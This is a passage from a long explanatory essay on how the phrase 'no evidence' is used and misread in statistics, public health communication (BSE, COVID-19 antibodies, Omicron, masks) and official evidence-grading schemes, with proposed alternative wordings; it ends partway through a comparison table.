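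The main weakness of equivalence tests is this choice of limits. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses two experiments on whether the authority of a source affected people's judgements, treating differences of up to 0.20 standard deviations as negligible. One experiment passed and the other narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.051. Both would have passed with a limit of 0.25 and failed with a limit of 0.10.

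Some fields have agreed limits. Drug regulators, for example, accept two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In other fields, researchers can rarely justify their limits objectively, according to *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026). Koobs and Koning suggest reporting how large the effect could be, given the data, and letting readers judge whether that is small. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, a researcher might report that the coin is within about 9 percentage points of fair. Tomek and colleagues are less concerned about the difficulty of justifying limits, because others can challenge limits that are stated openly.

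People can also misread equivalence tests by taking a failure to show that two treatments are equivalent as proof of an important difference, which is the reverse of taking a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence. A small study will usually fail to show either a difference or equivalence.

Bayes factors avoid this problem because they can favour either hypothesis or neither. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* applied them to published research on children and adolescents. Of the results reported as non-significant, 43.6% leaned towards an effect. This share is harder to interpret because, for about 61% of those results, the original researchers had used a stricter threshold than usual, often a sensible precaution when running many tests. Half of all the non-significant results were "not worth a bare mention", a conventional label for very weak evidence.

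The coin table shows the main limitation of Bayes factors. Allowing for very large effects in the alternative hypothesis tends to strengthen the evidence for "no effect", because large effects predict the data badly. Fifty heads in 100 tosses gives a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of a fair coin if the alternative treats every bias as equally likely, but only about 1.7 if the alternative is limited to probabilities of heads between 40% and 60%. Authors therefore need to say what they compared "no effect" with, and why.

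Readers of a Bayesian analysis also need to know what question it answers. Hemming and colleagues cite a trial of blood plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients, in which the rate ratio for survival to 28 days was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.07. A Bayesian reanalysis put the probability of any benefit at 64%. Hemming and colleagues think this helps readers see that the trial did not prove the treatment useless. But "any benefit" includes benefits too small to matter, and the confidence interval leaves little room for a large one, so a reader who saw only the 64% could be too hopeful.

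### Grades of evidence

In *Rewriting results sections in the language of evidence* (2021), Muff and colleagues suggest that ecologists keep their tests but stop dividing results into significant and non-significant, and instead grade the evidence by its p-value. A p-value above 0.1 would be "little or no evidence" of an effect, one between 0.05 and 0.1 would be "weak evidence", and the grades would rise to "very strong evidence" below 0.001. Results with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 would then no longer sound like opposites.

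But the scale measures only evidence against the null hypothesis. Both coins fall into its lowest grade, although 50 heads in 100 is decent evidence of fairness and 7 heads in 10 is hardly evidence of anything. *Persistent loss of animal diversity on a rocky shore over nine decades* adopts this language with its own thresholds. It defines strong and weak evidence of an effect and calls everything else "no evidence for an effect". A reader cannot tell from that phrase whether the data were sparse or showed that the effect was tiny.

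Lakens (2021), in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values*, objects that a p-value cannot measure evidence without a specific alternative hypothesis. Muff and colleagues would put a p-value of 0.168 in the lowest grade. But in a simple test with normally distributed results and 50% power to detect the effect, this p-value is about 1.1 times as probable if the effect exists than if it doesn't. If the study had 99% power, the same p-value would be about 50 times as probable without the effect. At that power, even a "significant" p-value of 0.04 favours the null hypothesis by a factor of about three.

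Lakens also points out that three identical studies, each with a p-value of 0.168, give a significant result when combined (p ≈ 0.02). Combining them could not have produced evidence if each study had provided none. The streptokinase trials are a real example of this.

Bob O'Hara, one of Muff's co-authors, replied in the blog post *Why p-values should be interpreted as more than p-values* (boboh, 2021) that researchers usually have an alternative in mind, even if they do not state it, and that the proposal reflects how they use p-values in practice. This is a fair description of practice, but it doesn't answer Lakens's objection. "There is an effect" is too vague an alternative, because the calculation depends on the size of the effect.

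Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility*, think that the grades would do more good than harm, because P-values usually correlate well with likelihood ratios and vague words such as "weak" discourage false precision. They worry about the bottom of the scale, where readers could easily take a statement that the data "did not have any evidence" about an association to mean that there was no association. They would rather use the confidence interval to say which effects are most compatible with the data. For example, if 10 independent tosses gave 7 heads, someone could report that the result is compatible with a coin that lands heads anywhere from 35% to 93% of the time, which is harder to shorten to "the coin is fair".

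## What happened when officials and journalists said there was no evidence?

The phrase "no evidence" is also common outside research papers. *Epistemologies of evidence-based medicine* (Buts, Baker and colleagues, 2021) counted 4,402 uses of the word "evidence" in 3,476 online articles and blog posts. "No" came directly before it 229 times, or about once in every 19 uses, and only "the" and "of" came before it more often. Writers used "little evidence" 38 times and "insufficient evidence" 17 times.

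Two bloggers, writing eight years apart, used the words "there is no evidence of a link between", one about vaccines and autism and the other about the weedkiller glyphosate and several illnesses. Both wanted to refute people who believed in the link, and ended up insulting them. Buts and colleagues conclude that writers use such phrases mainly to persuade, and that they seldom say who assessed the evidence. In the glyphosate dispute, critics argue that the chemical is unsafe because nobody has proved it safe, while defenders argue that it is safe because nobody has proved it harmful.

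The articles came mostly from polemical and activist websites, so the sample probably overstates how often people use the phrase as a weapon. The counts also cannot show what readers inferred. Judging that requires knowing what researchers had found when somebody used the phrase, as we do in the following four cases.

### Beef and BSE

Vets in Britain identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef, so scientists relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a related disease of sheep. In 1987 a team led by Paul Brown, which had also reviewed the world literature, published the results of a 15-year investigation in France of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a related human brain disease. According to Cummings, this research was the basis for the statement that there was "no evidence that scrapie is transmissible to humans", and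 it was thorough enough to justify concluding that people do not catch scrapie.

That conclusion was reasonable, but it was about a different disease. There had been little time to look for human cases of BSE. If the disease took ten years or more to appear in people, there would almost certainly be no cases by 1990 whether or not people could catch it. The lack of cases therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the argument for safety depended on how closely BSE resembled scrapie.

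Suppose, using invented figures, that there was an 80% chance that BSE would behave like scrapie. The chance that it could infect people was 1% if it did and 40% if it did not, which gives an overall chance of about 9%. If new findings reduced the chance that BSE would behave like scrapie to 50%, the overall chance that it could infect people would rise to about 21%. Both before and after those findings, an official could truthfully say that there was no evidence of BSE infecting people, meaning that nobody had found a human case.

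In 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a cat, a species that scrapie was not known to infect. The BSE Inquiry's *Volume 1 Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reports that growing knowledge of BSE cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie. The government did not conceal this knowledge, but it repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe without saying that its view of the risk to humans had changed. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in public.

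The Inquiry also criticised how officials worded these assurances. Beef was supposed to be safe because of precautions such as keeping cattle brains and spinal cords out of human food. Some statements left out the precautions, and so conveyed "not merely that beef was safe but that BSE was not transmissible". People who hear only that beef is safe will probably assume they cannot catch BSE. If they hear that it is safe as long as abattoirs remove the dangerous parts, they can tell that officials think people might catch it.

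On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in the UK. The BSE Inquiry found that the earlier impression that people could not catch BSE was a significant reason why the public felt betrayed.

### Antibodies and a second infection

In April 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) responded to proposals to issue "immunity passports" to people who had recovered from COVID-19. It said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies "are protected from a second infection". Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, point out that readers could not tell whether scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it or had not yet looked.

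The WHO's briefing also said that no study had evaluated whether antibodies protected people from reinfection. To find out, researchers would have had to follow people who had recovered and compare their infection rate with other people's, and the pandemic was only a few months old. But the sentence about "no evidence" spread on social media, where many people saw it without this explanation.

There was good reason to expect some protection. People who recover from a viral infection are usually protected for at least a while, and this is true of other coronaviruses. Suppose a reader thought there was an 85% chance of some protection. Learning that nobody had studied the question should have left that probability unchanged. But if the reader assumed that somebody had very probably looked, and applied the likelihood ratio of 0.28 from the earlier model of a listener, the probability would have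 fallen to 61%.

The next day the WHO acknowledged that its statement had caused concern. It said it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that would give them some protection, but did not yet know how much or for how long. The clarification was consistent with the original statement but gave a very different impression.

Later research supported the clarification. In a study of more than 25,000 hospital workers in England, Hall and colleagues (2021) found that a previous infection reduced the risk of another by 84% over the following months. Protection against infection was much weaker once the Omicron variant arrived, so the WHO was also right to be cautious about how long immunity would last.

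### Was Omicron milder?

The Financial Times reported "no evidence" that Omicron was less severe than Delta. According to Astral Codex Ten, the article appeared the day after Alexander's original post criticising the phrase. The timing fits a study from Imperial College London, which found no sign that Omicron was milder but warned that there was still very little data on hospital admissions.

This differs from the WHO case because researchers had looked, though not thoroughly. Readers who took the headline to mean "Omicron is as dangerous as Delta" would have mistaken an inconclusive result for a finding. The Metaculus forecasters were more careful. Even their lowest forecast gave a 63% chance that Omicron was less lethal, and by the time the forecast reached 80%, the odds had more than doubled.

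Alexander calls this an unusually clear example of the difference between classical and Bayesian thinking, but classical statistics did not require the headline. A confidence interval would have shown that the data were compatible with both a milder variant and an equally severe one. The forecast concerned deaths, whereas the Imperial study looked at symptoms and hospital attendance, so it was reasonable for forecasters not to react strongly.

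The forecasters were right. Nyberg and colleagues (2022) analysed about 1.5 million cases in England and found that, after adjusting for differences such as age and vaccination, people with Omicron were 69% less likely to die than people with Delta.

### The Cochrane review of masks

In January 2023 Cochrane published an updated review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. It concluded that wearing surgical masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to how many people catch a flu-like or COVID-like illness. The lead author, Tom Jefferson, went further in an interview, saying "there is just no evidence that they make any difference". Many commentators reported that masks don't work.

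The trials compared people who received masks or encouragement to wear them with people who received neither. In the trials that reported flu-like or COVID-like illness, the relative risk was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, it was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). The second interval is compatible with anything from a 28% reduction in risk to a 42% increase.

Many participants did not wear their masks as instructed. In one Danish trial in the review, only 46% of the mask group said they had. Suppose a mask reduces infections by 30% among people who wear it properly, half of the mask group do so, and nobody else wears one. A trial would then find a reduction of about 15%, or a relative risk of 0.85. Both intervals include this value, so the review could not rule out a worthwhile benefit for people who wear masks consistently.

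In March 2023 Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said that "masks don't work" was an "inaccurate and misleading" interpretation of the review. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. It could not show whether wearing a mask reduced a person's own risk. She was right to distinguish promoting masks from wearing them, but "inconclusive" was more cautious than the review, which had rated its main results as moderately certain. For flu-like illness, the trials were fairly good evidence that promoting masks did not bring a large benefit.

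Jefferson's "no evidence" also depended on the restricted sense of evidence. Buts and colleagues cite Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, who argued early in the pandemic that people deciding whether to use masks should also consider the physics of droplets, research on mask materials and mathematical models. None of this measures how much a mask policy reduces infections, but it can affect how probable a benefit seems.

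Later research has not settled the question. In a 2024 trial of 4,647 Norwegian adults, Solberg and colleagues found that 8.9% of people asked to wear masks in public for two weeks reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of those who were not. The difference suggests a benefit, but participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported. The trial found no clear effect on COVID-19.

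### Did the speakers mean to mislead?

Mowshowitz proposed a "Law of No Evidence" in May 2021. As quoted in the forum post *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, it states that any claim that there is "no evidence" of something is "evidence of bullshit". Mowshowitz was responding to people who said there was no evidence that suspending the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had made Americans more hesitant about vaccination, although vaccinations had fallen sharply at the time. Mowshowitz thinks people deliberately use the phrase to exclude inconvenient facts, much as a court excludes inadmissible testimony.

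The post defends the law with the example of Bigfoot, the legendary ape-like creature. It argues that anyone who deliberately uses a phrase as vague as "no evidence of Bigfoot" is trying to present a lack of searching as a search that found nothing.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a person can say "no evidence" in good faith after examining the reported Bigfoot sightings and finding them worthless, because Bigfoot was improbable to begin with and no reason remains to consider it. Another said that ordinary people use "no evidence" to mean "nothing that would stand up in court", or even "no proof". A third restated the law as a matter of probability, saying that people are more likely to use the phrase when they are bullshitting than when they are trying to inform.

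Put that way, the law could be true but not very useful. Suppose one speaker in ten wants to mislead, and these speakers use the phrase twice as often as honest ones in the same situation. Hearing it would then raise the probability that a speaker wants to mislead from 10% to only 18%. These figures are invented, but the phrase is a weaker sign of bad faith because doctors write "there is no evidence to suggest" out of habit.

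Brown and de Barra are more cautious than Mowshowitz. They list confusing absence of evidence with evidence of absence among practices that are *potentially* non-honest, along with others such as reporting benefits without saying how large they are. They start from the philosopher Christian Miller's account of honesty as "reliably not intentionally distorting the facts as the agent sees them". People can fall short of this by lying, but also by not caring whether they are distorting the facts.

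A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. If a buyer asks whether a car has had mechanical problems, a seller who knows it often breaks down might reply that it drives very smoothly. Brown and de Barra call this paltering, and count it as deception because the seller intends to mislead. The WHO's statement would be paltering if its authors expected immunity and wanted readers to think there was none. Brown and de Barra do not claim to know this, and they say that it is especially hard to establish what an institution believes or intends. They do say that the ambiguity allowed the WHO to suggest a pessimistic view of immunity without making a prediction.

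Brown and de Barra suggest that a gap between what the evidence supports and what an organisation says is a sign, though not proof, of an intention to mislead, particularly if the organisation had an obvious reason to mislead. The statements about beef look worst by this standard. The government kept reassuring people after the scientific basis for reassurance had weakened, and it wanted to avoid a panic over beef. Yet the BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because it sincerely believed the risk was remote. Brown and de Barra say that even the minister's beefburger is compatible with honesty if he thought it was safe. The government may still have cared too little about the impression it gave, which would count as non-honest under their broader definition.

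The WHO had a reason to sound pessimistic, since it opposed immunity passports. But it said in its briefing that nobody had studied the question, and it corrected the impression within a day. Both actions are more likely if the wording was careless than if it was deliberate, although public criticism may have forced the correction.

In the Omicron case, what happened after the headline supports Mowshowitz's account better than the headline itself does. The original study had reported an inconclusive result. Mowshowitz complained that people turned a lack of evidence that Omicron was milder into a claim that it definitely was not, and that they called anyone who speculated otherwise irresponsible. In the mask case, a review's lead author used "no evidence" in a way that undermined official advice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the phrase mainly helps authorities control what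 people think, but it fits Buts and colleagues' finding that people on opposing sides use it to persuade.

Some of Mowshowitz's critics blame incentives. One suggested that officials say "there is no evidence" because they could be punished for a judgement that turned out to be wrong. This could plausibly explain the WHO's wording, since it would have faced severe criticism if people had died after relying on a prediction of immunity. It does not explain the beef statements, because a minister who declares beef safe is taking that kind of risk, and Jefferson was not avoiding a judgement either.

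Sotala offers a more innocent explanation, which is professional habit. Scientists who say there is no scientific evidence for a new diet assume for now that it will fail, because most such ideas fail when tested.

Assuming a claim is false until somebody proves it makes sense for miracle diets, but it works badly when the claim was probable from the start. Most people who recover from a viral infection gain some protection, and the forecasters already thought Omicron was probably less lethal, so in both cases the assumption was a poor guide to what was true. With BSE, it meant assuming that a possible danger did not exist. Scientists may therefore say "no evidence" in good faith and still mislead people, because the reason for their default does not apply in these cases.

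No single motive fits all four cases. Officials do sometimes shape what they say to influence behaviour. Brown and de Barra report that Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to the US president, acknowledged adjusting his public estimate of how many people needed vaccination for herd immunity to suit what he thought people were ready to hear. But we know this from his own account, and nobody could have inferred it from the wording of his estimates. Without an admission or internal documents, the phrase "no evidence" is weak evidence of what a speaker intended.

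### The case for discouraging premature action

Officials have to consider what people will do as well as what they will believe. If the WHO had first said that recovered patients were probably immune, some of them might have stopped taking precautions, and governments might have introduced immunity passports before anyone knew how long protection lasted. It could have seemed safer to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

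But "no evidence" does not always encourage caution, as the four cases show.

| Claim said to lack evidence | What readers might conclude | What the wording would discourage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSE infects people | Beef carries no risk | Avoiding beef |
| Antibodies prevent reinfection | There is no immunity | Issuing immunity passports |
| Omicron is milder than Delta | Omicron is just as dangerous | Relaxing precautions |
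| Masks reduce infections | Masks don't work | Wearing masks |

The wording favoured precautions in the antibody and Omicron cases but discouraged them in the mask and BSE cases. Anyone who defends the phrase as a way to prevent premature action therefore has to say which action would be premature. The answer depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so a lack of evidence alone cannot settle it.

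Officials can also recommend caution without making people underestimate the probability of a claim. The case against immunity passports, for example, held even if immunity was likely. Suppose that 5% of a population had been infected, and that an antibody test gave a positive result for 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 45 who had been infected and about 48 who had not would test positive. More than half of the passports would go to people who had never had the virus, even if everyone who recovered was completely immune.

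The same is true of Omicron. If a variant is half as deadly but infects three times as many people, it kills 50% more people. A health minister could therefore believe that Omicron was milder, say so, and still ask people to be careful.

Explanations like these take longer, and officials may fear that the public will remember only "probably immune" or "milder". Brown and de Barra describe communicators who distort a fact because they expect people to misinterpret the accurate version. They would not call this honest, but they leave open whether it can be justified. The justification is strongest in an emergency, when there is no time to explain and a misunderstanding could kill people. It was much weaker for BSE, because the government had years to explain that the safety of beef depended on precautions.

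The WHO could correct the impression it had given and still discourage immunity passports. It said that most infected people would probably gain some protection, but that nobody knew how strong the protection was or how long it would last. That uncertainty was still a good reason not to issue passports.

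## Which wordings have been proposed as neutral, and how well do they work?

Scott Alexander, who objected to "no evidence" in science journalism, suggested two replacements. If nobody has investigated snake oil and the journalist has no strong opinion about it, the headline should be "No Evidence Either Way About Whether Snake Oil Works". If the world's leading doctors and scientists think it is useless, it should be "Scientists: Snake Oil Doesn't Work". Alexander conceded that the second headline might sound less authoritative, because it reports the beliefs of people who could be wrong. *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (2021), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, approvingly quotes his comparison of giving up the old phrase to breaking an addiction.

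"Either way" avoids naming only one hypothesis. A commenter on an online forum objected that it still suggests the evidence does not exist, when nobody has looked. If your partner asks whether there is any milk and you haven't opened the fridge, you say you haven't checked, not that there is none.

The commenter is right about what the phrase leaves out, but the omission misleads listeners less than it does in "no evidence that X". Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody has studied X, and that a study would find evidence for X 80% of the time if X is true and evidence against X 80% of the time if X is false. The chance of having no evidence either way is then 28% whether or not X is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A listener who gave X a 50% chance would keep that estimate, even if the study they imagined never took place. After "no evidence that X", the same listener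 would lower the estimate to 22%.

This works only if research is as likely to find evidence against a false X as evidence for a true one. A few striking cases may reveal that a drug is harmful, whereas showing that it is safe takes large studies. If a study would find evidence against a false X only 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio for "no evidence either way" is 0.28 divided by 0.73, or 0.38, and the listener's confidence in X falls from 50% to 28%. Even a listener who stays at 50% may think that researchers have tried and failed, and so expect too little from another study.

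"No evidence either way" also fits fewer situations than it seems to. It is false when a thorough search has found nothing, because that result counts against the claim. It is false for light therapy for dementia too, because some studies support the treatment.

### Describing the research instead

Salisbury recommends avoiding the word "evidence". A 2024 Biotext style guide tells writers to cut adjectives such as "good", "compelling" and "poor" from statements about evidence and describe the research itself. "Poor evidence" might become "two small trials", which readers can judge for themselves.

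The abstract of the 2002 review of light therapy, for example, states that the "reviewers found no trials" on which to base conclusions about the treatment. This is safer than "nobody has studied the treatment", which a single unpublished trial would make false. It also makes clear that the reviewers searched for research and that the research itself was missing. But "found no trials" leaves out other kinds of study, so a reader may need to know which kinds the reviewers would have counted.

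When a speaker doesn't describe the search, listeners can ask about it. In his IASE article, Simon Raper advises journalists to ask what studies have looked for the evidence, as well as whether there is evidence for the opposite view. Asking about the search works only if the speaker knows the answer. The forum post *"No evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality* retells a story about a doctor who said there was no evidence that more chemotherapy would help a patient who had already responded well. When a relative asked whether many studies had found no benefit or there were too few studies to tell, the doctor did not understand the difference.

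"Inconclusive" at least implies that somebody has done some research. But writers may use it for every non-significant result, including results that nearly rule out an important effect. *Communicating evidence*, a guide for the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, gives a rule for when the word is justified. Evaluators work out the smallest effect that their study had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the standard error (a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth), and compare it with the smallest effect that would matter.

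Suppose officials test a letter reminding people to renew a permit, and care only if it raises the renewal rate by at least 3 percentage points.

1. If the standard error is 2 points, the smallest detectable effect is 5.6 points. The study could easily have missed an effect that matters, so a non-significant result is inconclusive.
2. If the standard error is 1 point, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 points. The evaluators may then be able to conclude that the letter has no meaningful effect, though OES warns that this case is trickier.

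An inconclusive result can still be weak evidence. With a standard error of 2 points, the study had a 32% chance of reaching significance if the letter raised renewals by 3 points. Someone who thought a 3-point effect and no effect equally likely, and then learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability of the effect from 50% to about 42%. If the standard error had been 1 point, the probability would fall to about 14%.

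### Reasons, ignorance and numbers

The forum post *Heuristic* proposes replacing "no evidence" with "no reason". Under this test, the original sentence is acceptable if both versions seem equally true, and probably misleading if the "no reason" version is obviously false. The post's example is the claim that there is "no evidence to suggest" that holding onto the tail of a plane during take-off is dangerous. This may be true in the restricted sense that presumably nobody has run the study, but it is obviously false that there is "no reason to suggest" it.

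This is a good quick test, because "reason" covers everything that counts as evidence in the probabilistic sense. But "no reason" is often a worse wording than "no evidence". It still names only one side and leaves unclear whether anyone searched, and it makes a stronger claim. The light therapy reviewers could not truthfully have written "there is no reason to think it helps", because they knew of promising results in other groups.

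People also disagree about what counts as a reason. One commenter on the post warned that the test can mislead people, and gave the example of "there is no reason to suggest" that vaccines cause autism. Nobody can properly assess that claim without research, and it may even seem obviously false to a parent whose child first showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination.

Saying "We don't know whether X" avoids these problems by admitting ignorance, but it fits too many situations. A doctor who has not read the trials can say it as truthfully as an expert who has read them all and found them contradictory. It helps to add why nobody knows, as Sotala's imagined scientist could have done by explaining that a new method's successes might be coincidence and that it is very hard to find out whether the method works.

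A writer can also state a probability, as the Metaculus forecasters did for Omicron. But a single number combines the new evidence with the forecasters' prior, and a reader with a different prior cannot separate the two. It is better to also give the forecast from before the study. Someone who saw both forecasts Astral Codex Ten reported could tell that the forecasters already expected a milder variant and that the study changed their forecast only a little.

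### Official categories

Some organisations report missing evidence so often that they have fixed categories for it. Forensic science has the most exact ones. ENFSI (2024), a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, tells scientists to compare how probable their findings are under two competing propositions, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. If the ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is between 2 and 10, the findings give "weak support" for one proposition over the other. Above a million, they give "extremely strong support". The wording for a ratio of 1 is "The forensic findings do not support one proposition over the other." The scientist can also write that the findings "provide no assistance in addressing the issue".

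In ordinary speech, "there's no evidence either way" could mean that the findings are neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1, or that nobody can work out the ratio. Scientists cannot evaluate the findings if they know too little to assign a ratio. They also cannot do so if nobody can formulate an alternative to the prosecution's account, in which case they should state clearly that they are not reporting on the value of the findings.

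ENFSI treats a failed search as a finding. In one example, a suspect is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window, and a scientist expects to find many fragments from both sheets of glass on the suspect's clothes. The scientist finds only two fragments, both matching the same sheet. Reporting only that these two probably came from the window would be misleading. The scientist must also take into account that there were so few fragments and that none matched the other sheet, since both facts count against the accusation.

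The guideline also warns that readers may take "weak support" for one proposition as strong support for the other, a mistake that resembles the weak evidence effect. To prevent this, it recommends naming the alternative and, if necessary, adding an explanation. It is unclear how well this works, because studies of how people understand likelihood ratios have rarely tested those expressed in words.

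The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, judges whether substances and activities can cause cancer. For studies of people, its rules distinguish "inadequate evidence regarding carcinogenicity" from "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" (IARC, 2019). The second category requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure, agree with each other and have narrow confidence intervals. Because cancers sometimes take more than 20 years to appear, studies that follow people for much less than about 30 years cannot support this category. By this standard, the lack of human cases in 1990 would not have counted as evidence that BSE did not infect people.

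"Inadequate evidence" is a much looser category. It applies if data are missing or poor, or if good studies disagree, so it combines three of the five situations that "no evidence" can describe. The rules for laboratory evidence about how a substance might cause cancer are looser still, because they list both negative results and a lack of data among the common grounds for calling the evidence "inadequate".

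More information is lost when IARC combines the human, animal and laboratory evidence into a single classification. Anything that fits no other group usually goes into Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". Under the rules, this is "not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety", and it often means there are large gaps in the research. Coffee is also in Group 3, although Certifico's *List of Classifications by cancer site* (2025), a copy of the agency's list, notes "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" for five types of cancer, including breast and prostate cancer. A reader who sees only "Group 3" cannot distinguish coffee from an untested chemical. The agency may add that a substance is "well-studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity", but this is optional.

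The US Preventive Services Task Force separates the two cases more visibly. Under its *Grade Definitions*, it gives a service a grade D, and recommends against it, if the panel is at least moderately certain that the service brings no overall benefit or does more harm than good. It issues an "I statement" if the evidence is "insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms" because it is lacking, poor or conflicting.

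A service can move between these categories in ways that "no evidence" would hide. *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation* describes how the Task Force recommended against screening children for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, in 1996 and 2004, but later changed to an I statement. The 2004 recommendation relied on a brief, low-quality summary of the research, and a much better review later made the Task Force less certain.

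Braithwaite's proposed replacements for "there is no evidence to suggest", quoted in the BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013), follow the same grades. Two are for inconclusive evidence, and differ in whether the doctor's other knowledge suggests an answer. This distinction is useful because it lets a doctor mention a prior belief without presenting it as a research finding. Another, "this has been proven to have no benefit", is meant to match grade D. The match is imperfect because the Task Force also gives grade D to services that help some people but harm more.

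GRADE, which Cochrane uses, describes the size of an effect separately from how certain it is. *Definitely Maybe*, by Smith, Middleton and Wager, surveyed Cochrane reviews published in 2000 and found that the words for uncertainty varied considerably, so reviewers needed some such system. Reviewers who follow GRADE now usually write that a treatment "reduces" a risk if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate and "may reduce" it if low. At the lowest level, they write that "the evidence is very uncertain" about the effect.

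Cochrane's conclusion about masks, "probably makes little or no difference", therefore means something quite different from "very uncertain". GRADE's weak point is "may reduce", which readers who don't know the system may take as a hint that the treatment works, although "may" also allows that it doesn't. Holst and colleagues found it uncertain whether GRADE language helps the public at all.

| Scheme | Too little evidence | Evidence against |
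| --- | --- | --- |
| ENFSI | No evaluation of the findings | Findings support the alternative proposition |
| IARC, for studies of people | "Inadequate evidence regarding carcinogenicity" | "Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" |
| USPSTF | I statement | Grade D |
| GRADE and Cochrane | "The evidence is very uncertain" | "Little or no difference", with a level of certainty |

### How users respond to "insufficient evidence"

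The Task Force used to conclude that the evidence was "insufficient to recommend for or against" a service. Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, writing for the Task Force, report that some doctors called this "useless" or "worse than useless", because they still had to tell patients something.

At a workshop in 2005, Task Force members considered whether to "nuance the I" by adding a suggestion for or against the service. They decided not to, because doctors might then routinely offer services without even moderate certainty that the benefits outweighed the harms. Instead, the Task Force began to provide four kinds of information: how much suffering the condition causes, how much harm the service could do, how much money and time it takes, and how common the service already is.

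Most of this information does not affect the probability that a service works. It helps people decide what to do without knowing. Measuring teenagers' blood pressure takes little effort if a doctor is already measuring their height and weight, so a doctor might choose to do it. CT scans for lung cancer produced many false alarms, some of which led to invasive tests, so a doctor might have advised against them even for smokers. (In 2013, after a large trial, the Task Force recommended the scans for people whose smoking put them at high risk. "Insufficient" had not meant "ineffective".)

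GRADE has no equivalent of an I statement, so its panels must recommend for or against, weakly or strongly. Petitti and colleagues suggest that this suits treatment, because a sick patient needs a decision, whereas not offering a healthy person an unproven test is acceptable. So an I statement can be neutral about whether a test works and still favour leaving things as they are.

Some readers apparently take an I statement as a rejection. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (2023) reminds family doctors that an I statement "is not the same as a recommendation against the service". A sister panel, the Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF), reviews public health programmes and uses the labels "Recommended", "Recommended Against" and "Insufficient Evidence". The CPSTF's *Evidence Gaps* page says that the last label "does not mean the intervention does not work".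 Organisations probably publish such reminders because they expect readers to make this mistake.

Ellis, in *Evaluating the use of community preventive services task force insufficient evidence findings*, states that researchers and other users often misunderstand the task force's findings of insufficient evidence. Alston, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Familiarity With and Use of Insufficient Evidence Findings*, interviewed 42 researchers and research funders in 2017, most of them at the US National Institutes of Health. Forty were at least somewhat familiar with the concept of insufficient evidence, but 22 were unfamiliar with the task force's own findings of it. Fewer still understood that the task force intended these findings as a call for more research. The interviews give only limited support to Ellis's statement, because they used a convenience sample and mainly measured whether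 participants had heard of the findings and used them.

*How to Improve Communication of Insufficient Evidence Findings from Systematic Reviews* (Shaikh, Melvin and colleagues, 2015) draws on 15 interviews, 63 survey responses, published research and the practices of other organisations. It recommends defining the terms and identifying the specific gaps in the evidence. This is sensible because "insufficient" could mean that there are no studies, bad studies or contradictory ones. But neither project asked people who had read the label how likely they thought a programme was to work, so we don't know whether "insufficient evidence" shifts their beliefs.

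### Comparing the wordings

The table applies the main wordings to the claim that a drug helps patients. It covers the five situations described at the start: nobody has looked, a weak search found nothing, a strong search found nothing, the evidence is mixed, and there is evidence against the claim. The last column is partly guesswork, because experiments have not compared most of these phrases directly.

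| Wording | When it is true | Reveals whether anyone searched? | Names one side only? | Probability it may suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No evidence that it helps" | All except mixed evidence | No | Yes | Low |
| "No evidence either way" | Nobody has looked; almost true after a weak search | No | No | One half |
| "Nobody has studied whether it helps" | Nobody has looked | Yes | Partly | None in particular |
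| "The studies are inconclusive" | Weak search; mixed evidence | Yes | No | One half |
| "No reason to think it helps" | All except mixed evidence, if background knowledge offers no reason either | No | Yes | Very low |
| "We don't know whether it helps" | All five, unless the evidence settles the matter | No | Partly | One half |
| "We searched for trials and found…" | All five, with different details | Yes | Depends on the details | Depends on the details |
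| "We think there is a 30% chance that it helps" | All five, if that is the writer's estimate | No | Partly | 30% |

The wordings marked "partly" treat "it helps" and "it does not help" alike, but do not mention that the drug might do harm. Only a description of the search can both fit all five situations and tell readers which one applies. The writer has to fill in the details each time, so it isn't a single wording. The earlier examples could be reworded as follows.

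| Situation | Fuller wording |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has looked | "We searched for trials of bright light therapy for sleep problems in people aged 60 and over, and found none. The therapy has shown promise in other groups." |
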